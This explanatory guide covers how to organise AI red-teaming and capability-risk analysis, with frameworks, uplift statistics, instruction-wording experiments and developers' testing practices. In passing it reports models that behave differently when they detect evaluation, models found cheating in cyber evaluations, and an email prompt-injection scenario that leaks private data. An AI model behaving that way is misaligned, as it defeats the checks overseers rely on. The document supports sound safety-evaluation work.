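# Organising the red-teaming of AI capabilities with dedicated teams, AI pipelines and open communities

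## What a capability-risk analysis is and who can carry it out

A capability-risk analysis is a structured study of what an AI system can do and what harm could result. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups carry out these studies, usually on large general-purpose models and often before release. The analysts also examine who could cause harm with the system and how much it increases those people's ability to do so, compared with the tools they already had. This increase is called uplift. A model that repeats what any search engine returns may look alarming yet give no uplift.

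Much of the work in a capability-risk analysis is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system show harmful abilities or failures so that its makers can deal with them. Analysts also draw evidence from written tests, experiments with volunteers and records of real misuse.

An analysis can produce three kinds of result, and it is easy to report one as another. The first is a possible route to harm, which is an argument that a certain sort of person could use the system to take certain steps towards a certain harm. This argument rests on a threat model (a statement of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and with what resources) and may involve no test. The second is a demonstrated ability, which is an observation that the system did something under recorded conditions and that another person can make it do so again. The third is a failed safeguard, which is also an observation,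 but about a measure that is meant to stop a model from using or sharing an ability it has, such as training to refuse certain requests. Someone who coaxes a model into writing a forbidden text has shown that the refusal failed, but has not shown whether the text would be useful to a criminal.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides inquiry into a malicious use Y of an AI system X into three stages. Plausibility is whether X can do Y at all, performance is how well X does Y, and observed use is whether people actually use X to do Y. Someone must first choose which malicious uses to study, for example by asking domain experts or reviewing past misuse of related technology, and the framework reduces uncertainty only about those uses.

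A harmless Y is enough to show how the stages differ. In an invented programme, 12 research groups have eight weeks and $200,000 to study a new model's ability to run persuasion campaigns. As a safe stand-in for a political influence operation, the groups choose a campaign to convince a small town's residents that the public library should open on Sundays.

At the plausibility stage, one success is enough. The groups list the skills the campaign requires (choosing audiences, writing in different voices, answering objections), agree on what would count as success, and then test the model. If, after some prompting, it produces a plan and forty letters that a professional campaigner judges usable, the use is plausible. Goldstein and Sastry would still allow the use to be called plausible if the model fell slightly short, because better prompts, added tools or further training often make a model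 more capable. They suggest a safety margin to cover such gains, but concede that no standard threshold exists.

Performance is a matter of how many residents change their minds, how reliably, at what cost, and compared with what. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three experimental conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their measure of uplift is the ratio

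U = (performance of people with the AI) / (performance of people without it).

If volunteers with a search engine win over 4 residents in every 100, and volunteers with the model win over 6, then U = 6/4 = 1.5. If the model alone also wins over 6, the volunteers probably did little more than pass on its letters. When people without the AI score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a wholly new capability. The ratio doesn't show the absolute size of an effect. An increase from 1 resident in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 gives U = 3, which is higher than in the library example even though the effect matters much less.

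Goldstein and Sastry describe a similar, real experiment. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often than the human-written ones. This is evidence of how well AI-written letters perform, but it doesn't show whether anyone was flooding legislators with them.

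That is a matter for the observed-use stage, where the evidence comes from developers' monitoring of their own services, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry propose that analysts record the application, the actor and the frequency. In the library case, the groups might find no AI-written letters about Sunday opening, but several shopkeepers using the model to write reviews of their own shops. Both the application and the actor would then differ from the threat model, and the groups would have a new Y to test. Observed use is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, but it is incomplete because people who misuse a model tend to hide it and the cases investigators catch may differ from those they miss. An eight-week programme on an unreleased model cannot reach this stage, but it can establish plausibility and measure some part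 of performance.

### Where red-teaming came from, and why people dispute its meaning

The "red" in red-teaming comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators simulated attacks on classified systems. The practice is now fairly well understood in that field, where people with hacking skills try to break into a specific target.

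AI red-teaming has no settled practice. A 2023 US executive order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this definition leaves open which flaws count, who should look for them, and what happens after they are found. The six exercises they examined differed in goals, threat models, access and reporting, and they concluded that offering red-teaming as the remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a critical-thinking exercise about a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it, but in AI has narrowed to a search for flaws in finished models.

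Testers often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, as came up at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. This is the ambiguity with the most practical consequence for an organiser. A group that thinks its job is to break the model's defences will spend its time differently from one trying to get the best possible library campaign out of it, and an organiser who says only "red-team this" may get either.

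### Three ways to staff the work

In their 2024 case studies, Feffer and colleagues found three types of team: handpicked experts, crowds recruited on work platforms or at live events, and language models set to test themselves or one another. An organiser has roughly the same options.

| Option | Who does the work | What organisers expect it to be good at | What they must coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
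| Dedicated team | A small, selected and usually paid group that carries the analysis from start to end | Depth in a specialist field; long tasks; work with sensitive access | Recruitment, conflicts of interest, shared blind spots, confidentiality |
| AI pipeline | A chain of AI systems that proposes tests, runs them, judges the results and drafts the report | Volume, repetition and cheap variation | Instructions, errors by the judging model, computing budget, limits on what the systems may touch |
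| Open contribution | Many people outside the organising group, who come in through events, bounties, platforms or calls for tests | Breadth of languages, occupations and ideas | Rules, access, rewards, duplicate and invalid submissions |

The middle column lists expectations, and the evidence for them is uneven. A dedicated team's strengths and weaknesses depend largely on who employs it. Goldstein and Sastry note that a developer's own staff may know the system best but also have reason to play down what they find, while outside contractors bring wider expertise but often sign nondisclosure agreements. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) divides the core of an AI pipeline into an attack model, a target model and a judge model. The main argument for open contribution is broader coverage. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025)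 describes the main aim of red-teaming as a view of a system's entire "harm surface", which few small groups could see alone. Many specialists have urged developers to include public testing by third parties, but few developers have tried it, apart from some large public competitions.

These options can be combined. In the library study, a dedicated team could design the experiment with residents, a pipeline could produce several thousand variants of the letters, and an open call could bring in arguments that only a local person would think of.

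### What a clean result can and cannot show

A single failure that others can reproduce proves that a system has a problem, but a clean red-teaming result does not prove that it has none. The testers may have looked in the wrong place, the failure may be rare, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Goldstein and Sastry discuss this last possibility as the capability elicitation problem: a slightly better prompt, an extra tool or a second attempt can reveal an ability that long testing missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not imply low risks, especially where the red team had little access or few resources. A newer difficulty is that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging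 Risks* (2026).

None of this makes clean results worthless, and for one simple kind of test their worth is calculable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats each prompt as an independent trial. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts, testers need 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. If testers see no harmful answers in 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57 per cent, or about one answer in 174, at 95 per cent confidence. Such a result is therefore informative about common harms but provides almost no information about rare ones, and catastrophic harms may well be rare.

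Kaur also argues that for common harms, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one. The comparison is between harm rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, at which 520 prompts would produce on average about five and three failures respectively. A single failure is below both figures, so it also favours the lower rate. On whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure is strong evidence and that finding no failures is almost no evidence.

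The calculation also overstates the evidence from most real exercises. Test writers often produce families of prompts from a few templates, and the answers within a family resemble one another. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, they count as a single trial. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and real users may send different ones.

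For skilled, adaptive testing, it is better to ask, as Kaur proposes, how much more often the procedure succeeds against a dangerous model than against an acceptable one. In an illustration with invented rates, a testing campaign draws out the harm from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds no harm then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. To estimate the 90 per cent, testers need a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. If the procedure misses the ability in that model, failing to find it in another is only weak evidence that it is absent. The 12 groups in the example programme could supply close to 12 such trials if each starts from scratch and they do not share prompts.

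### Testing a safeguard and testing a capability

Most of the published evidence on crowds and automation comes from tests of safeguards. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gathered 228 works on red-teaming, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Their experiments use the customary measure, attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged successful. An AI judge scored each answer out of ten for how far the target model had complied with a harmful request, but nobody tested whether the advice would work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines what attack success rates can measure, also uses attempts to bypass a model's safety restrictions as its main case. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely include a baseline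 of what people could do with ordinary tools. A high success rate for a crowd or a pipeline therefore mostly means that the model complied with requests it was meant to refuse.

One success against a safeguard is already a finding, but one success in a capability test establishes only plausibility, and testers still have to measure reliability and uplift. The two kinds of test also differ in how to interpret failure, because a model that does not produce the library campaign may lack the ability or may have refused, or the testers may have lacked skill. CSET suggests including an unguarded version of the model when testing its guardrails, and the same comparison helps here. If the unguarded version runs the campaign and the guarded one declines, the model has the ability and the safeguard worked. If both run it, the safeguard failed or never covered the task. If both fail, the groups have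 not demonstrated the ability at that level of effort, and they can then train the model for the task. Goldstein and Sastry reason that a model that fails even after such training is unlikely to manage the task by default.

Some lessons from safeguard tests, chiefly those about organisation, should also apply to capability tests. Feffer and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", which is as true of abilities as of refusals. The earlier case studies found that testers short of time kept returning to areas where harmful outputs came easily. This behaviour doesn't depend on safeguards, so people with an hour to win a prize would presumably do the same in a capability test.

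Success rates, rankings of methods and detailed advice on wording are much less safe to borrow from tests of guarded models. In the 2026 experiments, attacks on a well-guarded model called GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, and 5.3 per cent when they named one specific severe harm. The researchers attribute the difference to refusals set off by the specific wording. That explanation would not apply to an unguarded model, where precise instructions might even help. Skill may not transfer either. Someone who is good at talking a model out of its refusals may not be able to tell a persuasive letter from a dull one, and an automated judge that detects compliance does not measure whether a letter would change its readers' minds.

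## Dividing the analysis into tasks and writing the instructions

If an organiser only asks 12 groups whether a new model is dangerously persuasive, most will probably test the letters it writes, because producing a letter takes minutes and recruiting a panel of residents takes weeks. To prevent this, the organiser can write down the threat model, turn it into questions, divide the questions into tasks that one contributor can finish, and state what evidence the contributor must return for each task.

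### Writing the threat model

In a survey of 23 red-teaming tools and resources, CSET treats the threat model as the choice that governs the others, because it determines which tests are in scope and which outputs count as harmful. Its worked examples have six fields: the system, the system's privileges, the people involved, the vulnerability, the downstream impact and a possible defence. In one example, an assistant can read and send a company's email, attackers hide instructions in a message, and private data leaks. A tool that tests for this attack reveals little about whether the same assistant might wreck the company's systems while working for an honest user.

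Those fields leave out the steps between the vulnerability and the impact. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from a hazard to a concrete harm. A well-formed scenario names the hazard, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. Meta states that it maps the causal pathways to catastrophe, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for not identifying the individual steps precisely enough. Leaving out the steps is a practical problem for an organiser, because the groups will divide those steps between them.

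The example programme's threat model can be short. Someone with access to the model wants to secretly change local opinion. They choose an audience, write letters to it, get the letters in front of readers, change some minds and conceal the source. The model's refusals, the moderators of local websites or the residents' own scepticism might stop them. If nothing does, the town makes a decision based on opinions that a hidden party produced. The tests use the Sunday-opening campaign, in text only, with volunteers, and nobody posts anything on a real website.

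"Someone" is still too vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. With these the programme can define four kinds of actor:

- an amateur with a laptop, a few free evenings and no campaign experience
- a pressure group with twenty members, good local knowledge and little money
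- a hired agency with professional writers and contact lists
- a state-backed office with a large staff and a year to spend

The attributes then become test conditions. A tester playing the amateur gets two hours and a search engine, while an experienced campaigner playing the agency gets a week. The actors may also gain different things from the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) distinguishes help that makes an actor more capable, help that lets the actor do more of the same, and entirely new risks. An agency that already writes well, for example, might mainly gain the ability to write more.

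The programme can adapt its stages from the model of disinformation campaigns in *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which borrows five stages from computer security: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation and post-exploitation. In the library campaign these become audience, writing, delivery, effect and concealment. Other schemes divide campaigns more finely. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) describes the DISARM framework, which breaks phases down into tactics and techniques, and a ten-step model by researchers at Meta. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of influence campaigns, has ten phases, including one for adaptation, after which a campaign may return to an earlier phase.

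Ten stages and four actors would make 40 units, probably too many for 12 groups to finish and check in eight weeks. Five stages would make 20 units but leave adaptation without a stage of its own. Loth and colleagues also warn that real stages overlap, repeat and run in parallel. They use the stages only to sort evidence, and an organiser should do the same.

### From questions to units

Each stage now needs a question that a test could answer. Evaluators can ask "Does an amateur with the model win over more residents than an amateur with a search engine, given the same two hours?" rather than "Is the model persuasive?" The more specific question also shows what kind of test to run. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) matches methods to questions in this way. A benchmark (a fixed set of test items) can establish how often a model gives the most accurate answer, but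 evaluators have to study people using AI assistants to learn whether the assistants improve their work. The table below pairs each stage of the library campaign with a question and the evidence that would answer it.

| Stage | Question for each actor | Evidence to return |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Does the model pick out residents whose minds might change? | Its choices beside those of a campaigner who had the same data |
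| Writing | Are the letters good enough to send? | Forty letters and the verdicts of two campaigners who do not know who wrote them |
| Delivery | Could this actor get the letters to readers with its own means? | A plan with costs, and a log of a trial on a closed test site |
| Effect | Do more readers change their minds than with ordinary tools? | Counts from a randomised trial that includes both conditions |
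| Concealment | Can readers tell that the letters have one source? | Results from volunteers who sort a mixed pile of letters by author |

Every unit should also report the model version, prompts, tools, any further training and the number of attempts, including failures. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, set similar terms in a 2025 call for proposals on capability tests. It asked applicants to document the model and every enhancement they added, and it preferred graded scores to pass or fail. Where a comparison with people was relevant, it was often interested in both professionals and novices who had adequate tools, incentives, time and training.

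An organiser can hand out a unit separately if it starts from a fixed input and ends in something that another person can check. Every owner of a delivery unit receives the same audience description and the same forty letters, so the delivery groups don't have to wait for the writing groups.

Some work should not be divided like this. The same group should run both conditions of an uplift experiment, with and without the model, because otherwise nobody could separate the model's contribution from the difference between the groups. Someone who has read all the results should compare the actors and make the final judgement of how serious the risk is.

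Testing the units separately also does not show whether the model could carry out a campaign from start to finish. Suppose the model completes each of the five stages in 80 per cent of runs. It would complete all five in 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of runs if the failures were independent, in 80 per cent if they all fell in the same runs, and in none if each stage failed in a different fifth of the runs. The separate results are compatible with any rate from zero to 80 per cent. They may also overstate the model's ability, because each test starts from a clean input, whereas in a real campaign a badly chosen audience would spoil every later stage.

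Open Philanthropy similarly argued that separate subtasks often help to tell weak models apart, but that a high score should require a model to work out, without supervision, which subtasks are necessary, how they relate and how to combine them. The example programme therefore needs some groups to run whole campaigns. These campaigns can also test adaptation, because the model has a chance to change its approach when residents reply.

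### A grid of twenty cells

Eight groups, A to H, share the 20 cells. Four of them own three cells each and act as second reader for two, and the other four own two each and act as second reader for three, so each group has five jobs. Groups I to L each take one actor and run the whole campaign without seeing the other groups' prompts. Week 1 is for the threat model and a trial of the instructions. One column of cells closes at the end of each week from week 2 to week 6, the whole-campaign tests close in week 7, and week 8 is for the report. The closing dates are only deadlines, so the owners of effect cells can start recruiting residents in week 1.

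The second reader repeats a sample of the owner's tests and checks that the evidence has the required form. To handle disagreements, the programme could copy a procedure used at Google DeepMind and described in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both sets of reasons and gave another rating.

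The grid below shows the owner, the second reader and the number of reports received by the end of week 6, all invented.

| Actor | Audience (closes week 2) | Writing (week 3) | Delivery (week 4) | Effect (week 5) | Concealment (week 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | A, E: 1 | B, F: **3** | C, G: 1 | D, H: 1 | E, A: 1 |
| Pressure group | F, B: 1 | G, C: 1 | H, D: 1 | A, D: 1 | B, E: 1 |
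| Hired agency | C, F: 1 | D, G: 1 | E, H: **0** | F, A: 1 | G, B: 1 |
| State-backed office | H, C: 1 | A, F: 1 | B, G: 1 | C, H: 1 | D, E: 1 |

The coordinator has received 21 reports for 20 cells, but no group tested how an agency would deliver its letters, and three groups tested how an amateur would write them. Two of those three, groups D and G, tried the amateur's letters as a warm-up for their own writing cells and sent in those results too. The coordinator can see the gap and the duplication only because every report is labelled with its cell.

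Three reports on one cell can be useful. If the groups worked independently, the second and third are replications, which an organiser might well have planned for an important cell. Here nobody planned them, and the time could have gone to the agency. The coordinator should have noticed the missing report when its column closed in week 4 and asked group H, the second reader, to take over the cell.

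An organiser may also leave a cell of the grid empty on purpose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* splits the risk space by actor, target and vector, then keeps only the most relevant combinations, partly on the basis of past cases. For instance, the least capable attackers typically do not go after well-guarded defence targets. This saves effort, but past cases are a poor guide to what a new model makes possible for the first time. The organiser should therefore record in each excluded cell why it was excluded, so that nobody mistakes it for an oversight.

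### How much the wording matters

Some evidence from human testers suggests that assigned tasks change what people look for. In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues generated a separate set of instructions for each of the 8,360 conversations that 225 testers conducted. A template specified which rule the tester should get the model to break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, which demographic group to target. Testers chose the topic themselves.

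The researchers then sorted these conversations, along with samples from two earlier exercises, into 20 themes. They concluded from a map of the results that STAR had good coverage and little clustering, but the three most common themes accounted for 56 per cent of the STAR conversations, compared with 52 per cent for an exercise by the developer Anthropic and 43 per cent for one at the DEF CON hacker convention. The common STAR themes were gender bias, racism and medical advice, much as the instructions intended. The instructions therefore seem to have steered testers effectively towards the intended topics, but not to have spread them more widely over all possible harms. The exercises also differed in their testers and models, so it is hard to attribute the results to the instructions alone.

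The 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues isolates the instructions better, though it uses AI systems instead of people. They reviewed the 228 earlier works and identified 13 dimensions on which instructions differ. Five concern the text: how narrow the domain is, how long the instructions are, whether they contain examples, whether they define harm, and what they allow. Three concern the testers' expertise, role and incentives. The other five are the target and the means of access to it, the evaluation method, the report format, the limits on time or queries, and whether testers work simultaneously.

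Red-teaming instructions vary widely in their detail, time limits and restrictions. One exercise asked people to make the AI "behave badly", while others supplied a taxonomy of harms. Human testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. They often received a list of things they must not do, whereas AI attackers were commonly told to ignore ethical and legal limits.

The researchers took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three domains (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity. The broad version named the domain, the middle version named a subdomain, and the narrow version added one specific harm. This produced 45 instruction sets. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each, and an automated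 routine refined them for use on five open-weight target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Removing failed responses left 20,812 usable attacks. One AI judge scored them all, and a score of at least six out of ten counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity of the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
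| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of specificity varied by domain, which the average does not show. The success rate fell at each step from broad to narrow for autonomy (from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent) and physical harm (from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent). For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7 per cent. No single level of detail is therefore best for every cell.

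The length of the instructions had the clearest statistical effect. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. It is less certain whether short or long instructions work better. Long ones did slightly better in the raw figures, but short ones did better once the analysis controlled for domain, template and target. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model, they found no clear difference between the two.

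Texts with examples had more successes and texts with definitions had fewer, perhaps because an example offers a pattern to copy and a formal definition triggers refusals. This is the weakest part of the study because the researchers assigned the domain and the specificity but only observed length, examples and definitions in the finished texts. Two of the five templates contained examples, and they may have differed from the other three in other ways that affected the results. The comparison for definitions has the same problem. With the stronger attacker, neither effect was statistically significant in the main test when the analysis allowed for other differences between templates (p = 0.083 and 0.182). Both became significant without that allowance, but the analysis then attributes the effects of those other differences to examples and definitions.

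A typical shift in risk domain changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical shift in target model. These factors would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the system under test.

That holds for the five open-weight targets but probably not much beyond them. Adding a well-defended commercial model as a sixth target raised the spread between targets from 0.273 to 1.742 on the log-odds scale, or from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7 in the odds. Estimates of spread from three domains and five models are rough in any case. The four instruction properties together explained about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and adding domain, template and target raised this to only 10 per cent.

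The researchers say that simulations do not replace studies with people. All five templates came from exercises with human testers, who can ask the organiser what a sentence means or ignore advice they think is poor. The study also relied on one judge, and another might have produced quite different rates. It does show that changing the wording alone, with the same attacker and target, can move a measured success rate by several percentage points.

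### What to vary, fix and publish

An organiser should vary which harm the instructions name and how narrowly they name it. In a writing cell, the owner could run half the attempts from a broad instruction (win support for Sunday opening) and half from a narrow one (win over shift workers who have never used the library). The same group should run both halves, because otherwise a difference in skill could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Trying versions with and without examples also takes little extra work. The evidence is too thin to justify leaving out definitions altogether, and reviewers need them to score the results. If some testers' instructions omit the definition of success, the scoring guide can still include it.

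Within a cell, the model version, time, number of attempts, scoring method and required evidence should stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's make-up, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change a result. If these change along with the wording, the results are no longer comparable.

The published report should include the instructions, because a success rate means little to a reader who doesn't know what the testers were trying to do. Feffer and colleagues found that some earlier reports printed their prompts in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Where the exact wording could help someone cause harm, they recommend describing it along the 13 dimensions. The report should also give the number of attempts that dropped out,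 which was 1,688, or 7.5 per cent, in their own experiment. It should include the grid too, with its exclusions and gaps. If group H cannot fill the agency's delivery cell before the report is due, the grid should show a zero there so that readers do not mistake an untested cell for a clean result.

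## Using a dedicated team

In the example programme, groups I to L are small dedicated teams that each run a whole campaign for one actor. If group K's actor is the hired agency, the group must get as good a campaign out of the model as a professional agency could, judge how good that campaign is, and work out how much the model contributed to it.

### Who belongs on the team

These jobs need different skills. A domain expert, here someone who has run local campaigns, knows what a real agency would do next and can tell a letter that would work from one that only reads well. An elicitation engineer gets the model to perform at its best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, lists the engineer's methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024): prompt design, adjusting the model's settings, further training, getting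 round safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and repeated turns.

The third member is a methodologist, who decides before testing starts what to compare the model with, how many attempts to make and who will score them. The methodologist also keeps the tasks used for tuning prompts separate from those in the final test, as AISI does, because tuning on the test would overstate the model's ability. In a small team, one person can do two of these jobs, but the engineer shouldn't do the scoring, because someone who has spent days on a prompt is badly placed to judge its output.

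### OpenAI's procedure for outside testers

OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, when it was preparing the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in four steps: choosing the testers, choosing the model versions they will use, giving them instructions and interfaces, and turning the results into decisions and repeatable tests.

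To choose testers, an organisation starts from a threat model and a list of open questions. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company's staff set the first priorities because they know what the model can do, and outside testers later refine or widen them. The priorities for the language model GPT-4 included natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI looked more for people with experience of bias and misleading images.

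OpenAI (2025) says that many testers come from a standing network of individual specialists, research institutions and civil society organisations. In *Early access for safety testing*, the company also invited safety researchers to apply. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on GPT-4o before its release. They tested successive versions of the model over several months.

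Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, each with its own drawback.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early version without safety measures | Which abilities are emerging | The full abilities of the finished model, because early versions are harder to use and less helpful |
| Pre-release version with some measures | Whether refusals work, and what later training has added | How safe the released product will be |
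| Pre-release version with measures in the model and around it | Whether the surrounding filters work too | Enforcement and monitoring in the real service |
| Released product | How everything works together for users | The chance to find problems before users do |

The model with no safety measures, in the first row, may perform too poorly in a capability test to show what the finished model can do, even though it sounds like the most dangerous version. Group K therefore needs a "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to answer every request, even a harmful one. AISI asks developers for such a version alongside the one they plan to release, and for the means to switch safeguards off and train the model further.

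OpenAI has provided helpful-only models for some of this work. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biology scenarios from start to finish on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI calls this expert probing and reserves "red-teaming" for stress tests of safeguards.

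Testers' instructions depend on the purpose of the exercise. Those looking for unknown risks can often explore freely, while those in a structured campaign are given set domains, threat models and a reporting format. The interface also affects what testers can do and see. Programmatic access suits large numbers of tests, the consumer product shows what users would see, and a feedback platform can display several answers side by side.

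Each tester records the prompt and answer (or the whole conversation), the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. OpenAI then decides whether an existing policy covers the example and, if none does, whether to write one or change the model's behaviour. Testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI built a test that detects departures from the preset voice. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts based on those the testers had written.

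Group K should log more than OpenAI's form covers. Besides what every unit in the programme reports, the log should include abandoned approaches, settings and the computing budget. The budget matters because UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing changes the measured ability. The team should also keep and read full transcripts. The institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a logged success may not be real. The final report can then state the question, the version and access, the comparison, the results with their uncertainty, and what the team did not test.

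### How other organisations arrange the work

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which was formed in 2018 and had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team finds risks but leaves the product teams to fix them. It starts from a possible harm and works back to the ways someone could cause it. It describes every finding in terms of the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor need not be malicious. In one operation the testers played users in distress, and in another they gave an image generator prompts about secretaries and bosses, ran each prompt 50 times, and counted the genders in the images.

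One of Microsoft's operations resembles the library study. The testers connected a language model to speech software to build a system that could try to talk a person into a scam. This showed that such a scam is plausible, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no figure for how many people it would deceive.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what models can do more than how particular products fail. *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (Anthropic, 2024) describes work with outside specialists on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous AI. The specialists help design and run the tests. They first probe the model by hand and then settle on a standard method, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations. The team's remit now includes prototype defences, and Anthropic lists among its recent work a service that looks for vulnerabilities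 in open-source software.

AISI is separate from the model developers. Its 2024 plan set out three tiers of testing, where a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. The first tier, automated tests, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. The second, manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, takes another one to two weeks. The third, full expert red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift study, takes several weeks. The experts either test predefined steps of a scenario or give the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets.

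### A trial that needed a laboratory

Some questions about uplift require more than expert judgement. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques and worked on a harmless stand-in. The trial ran for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each.

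An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. All participants had a four-hour lesson in using language models before they were assigned to a group. The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

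The researchers registered the trial before it began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Two couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples, so the staff who measured the samples did not know whose they were. The participants necessarily knew whether they had a language model.

The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with the models considerably reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate.

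Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no uplift.

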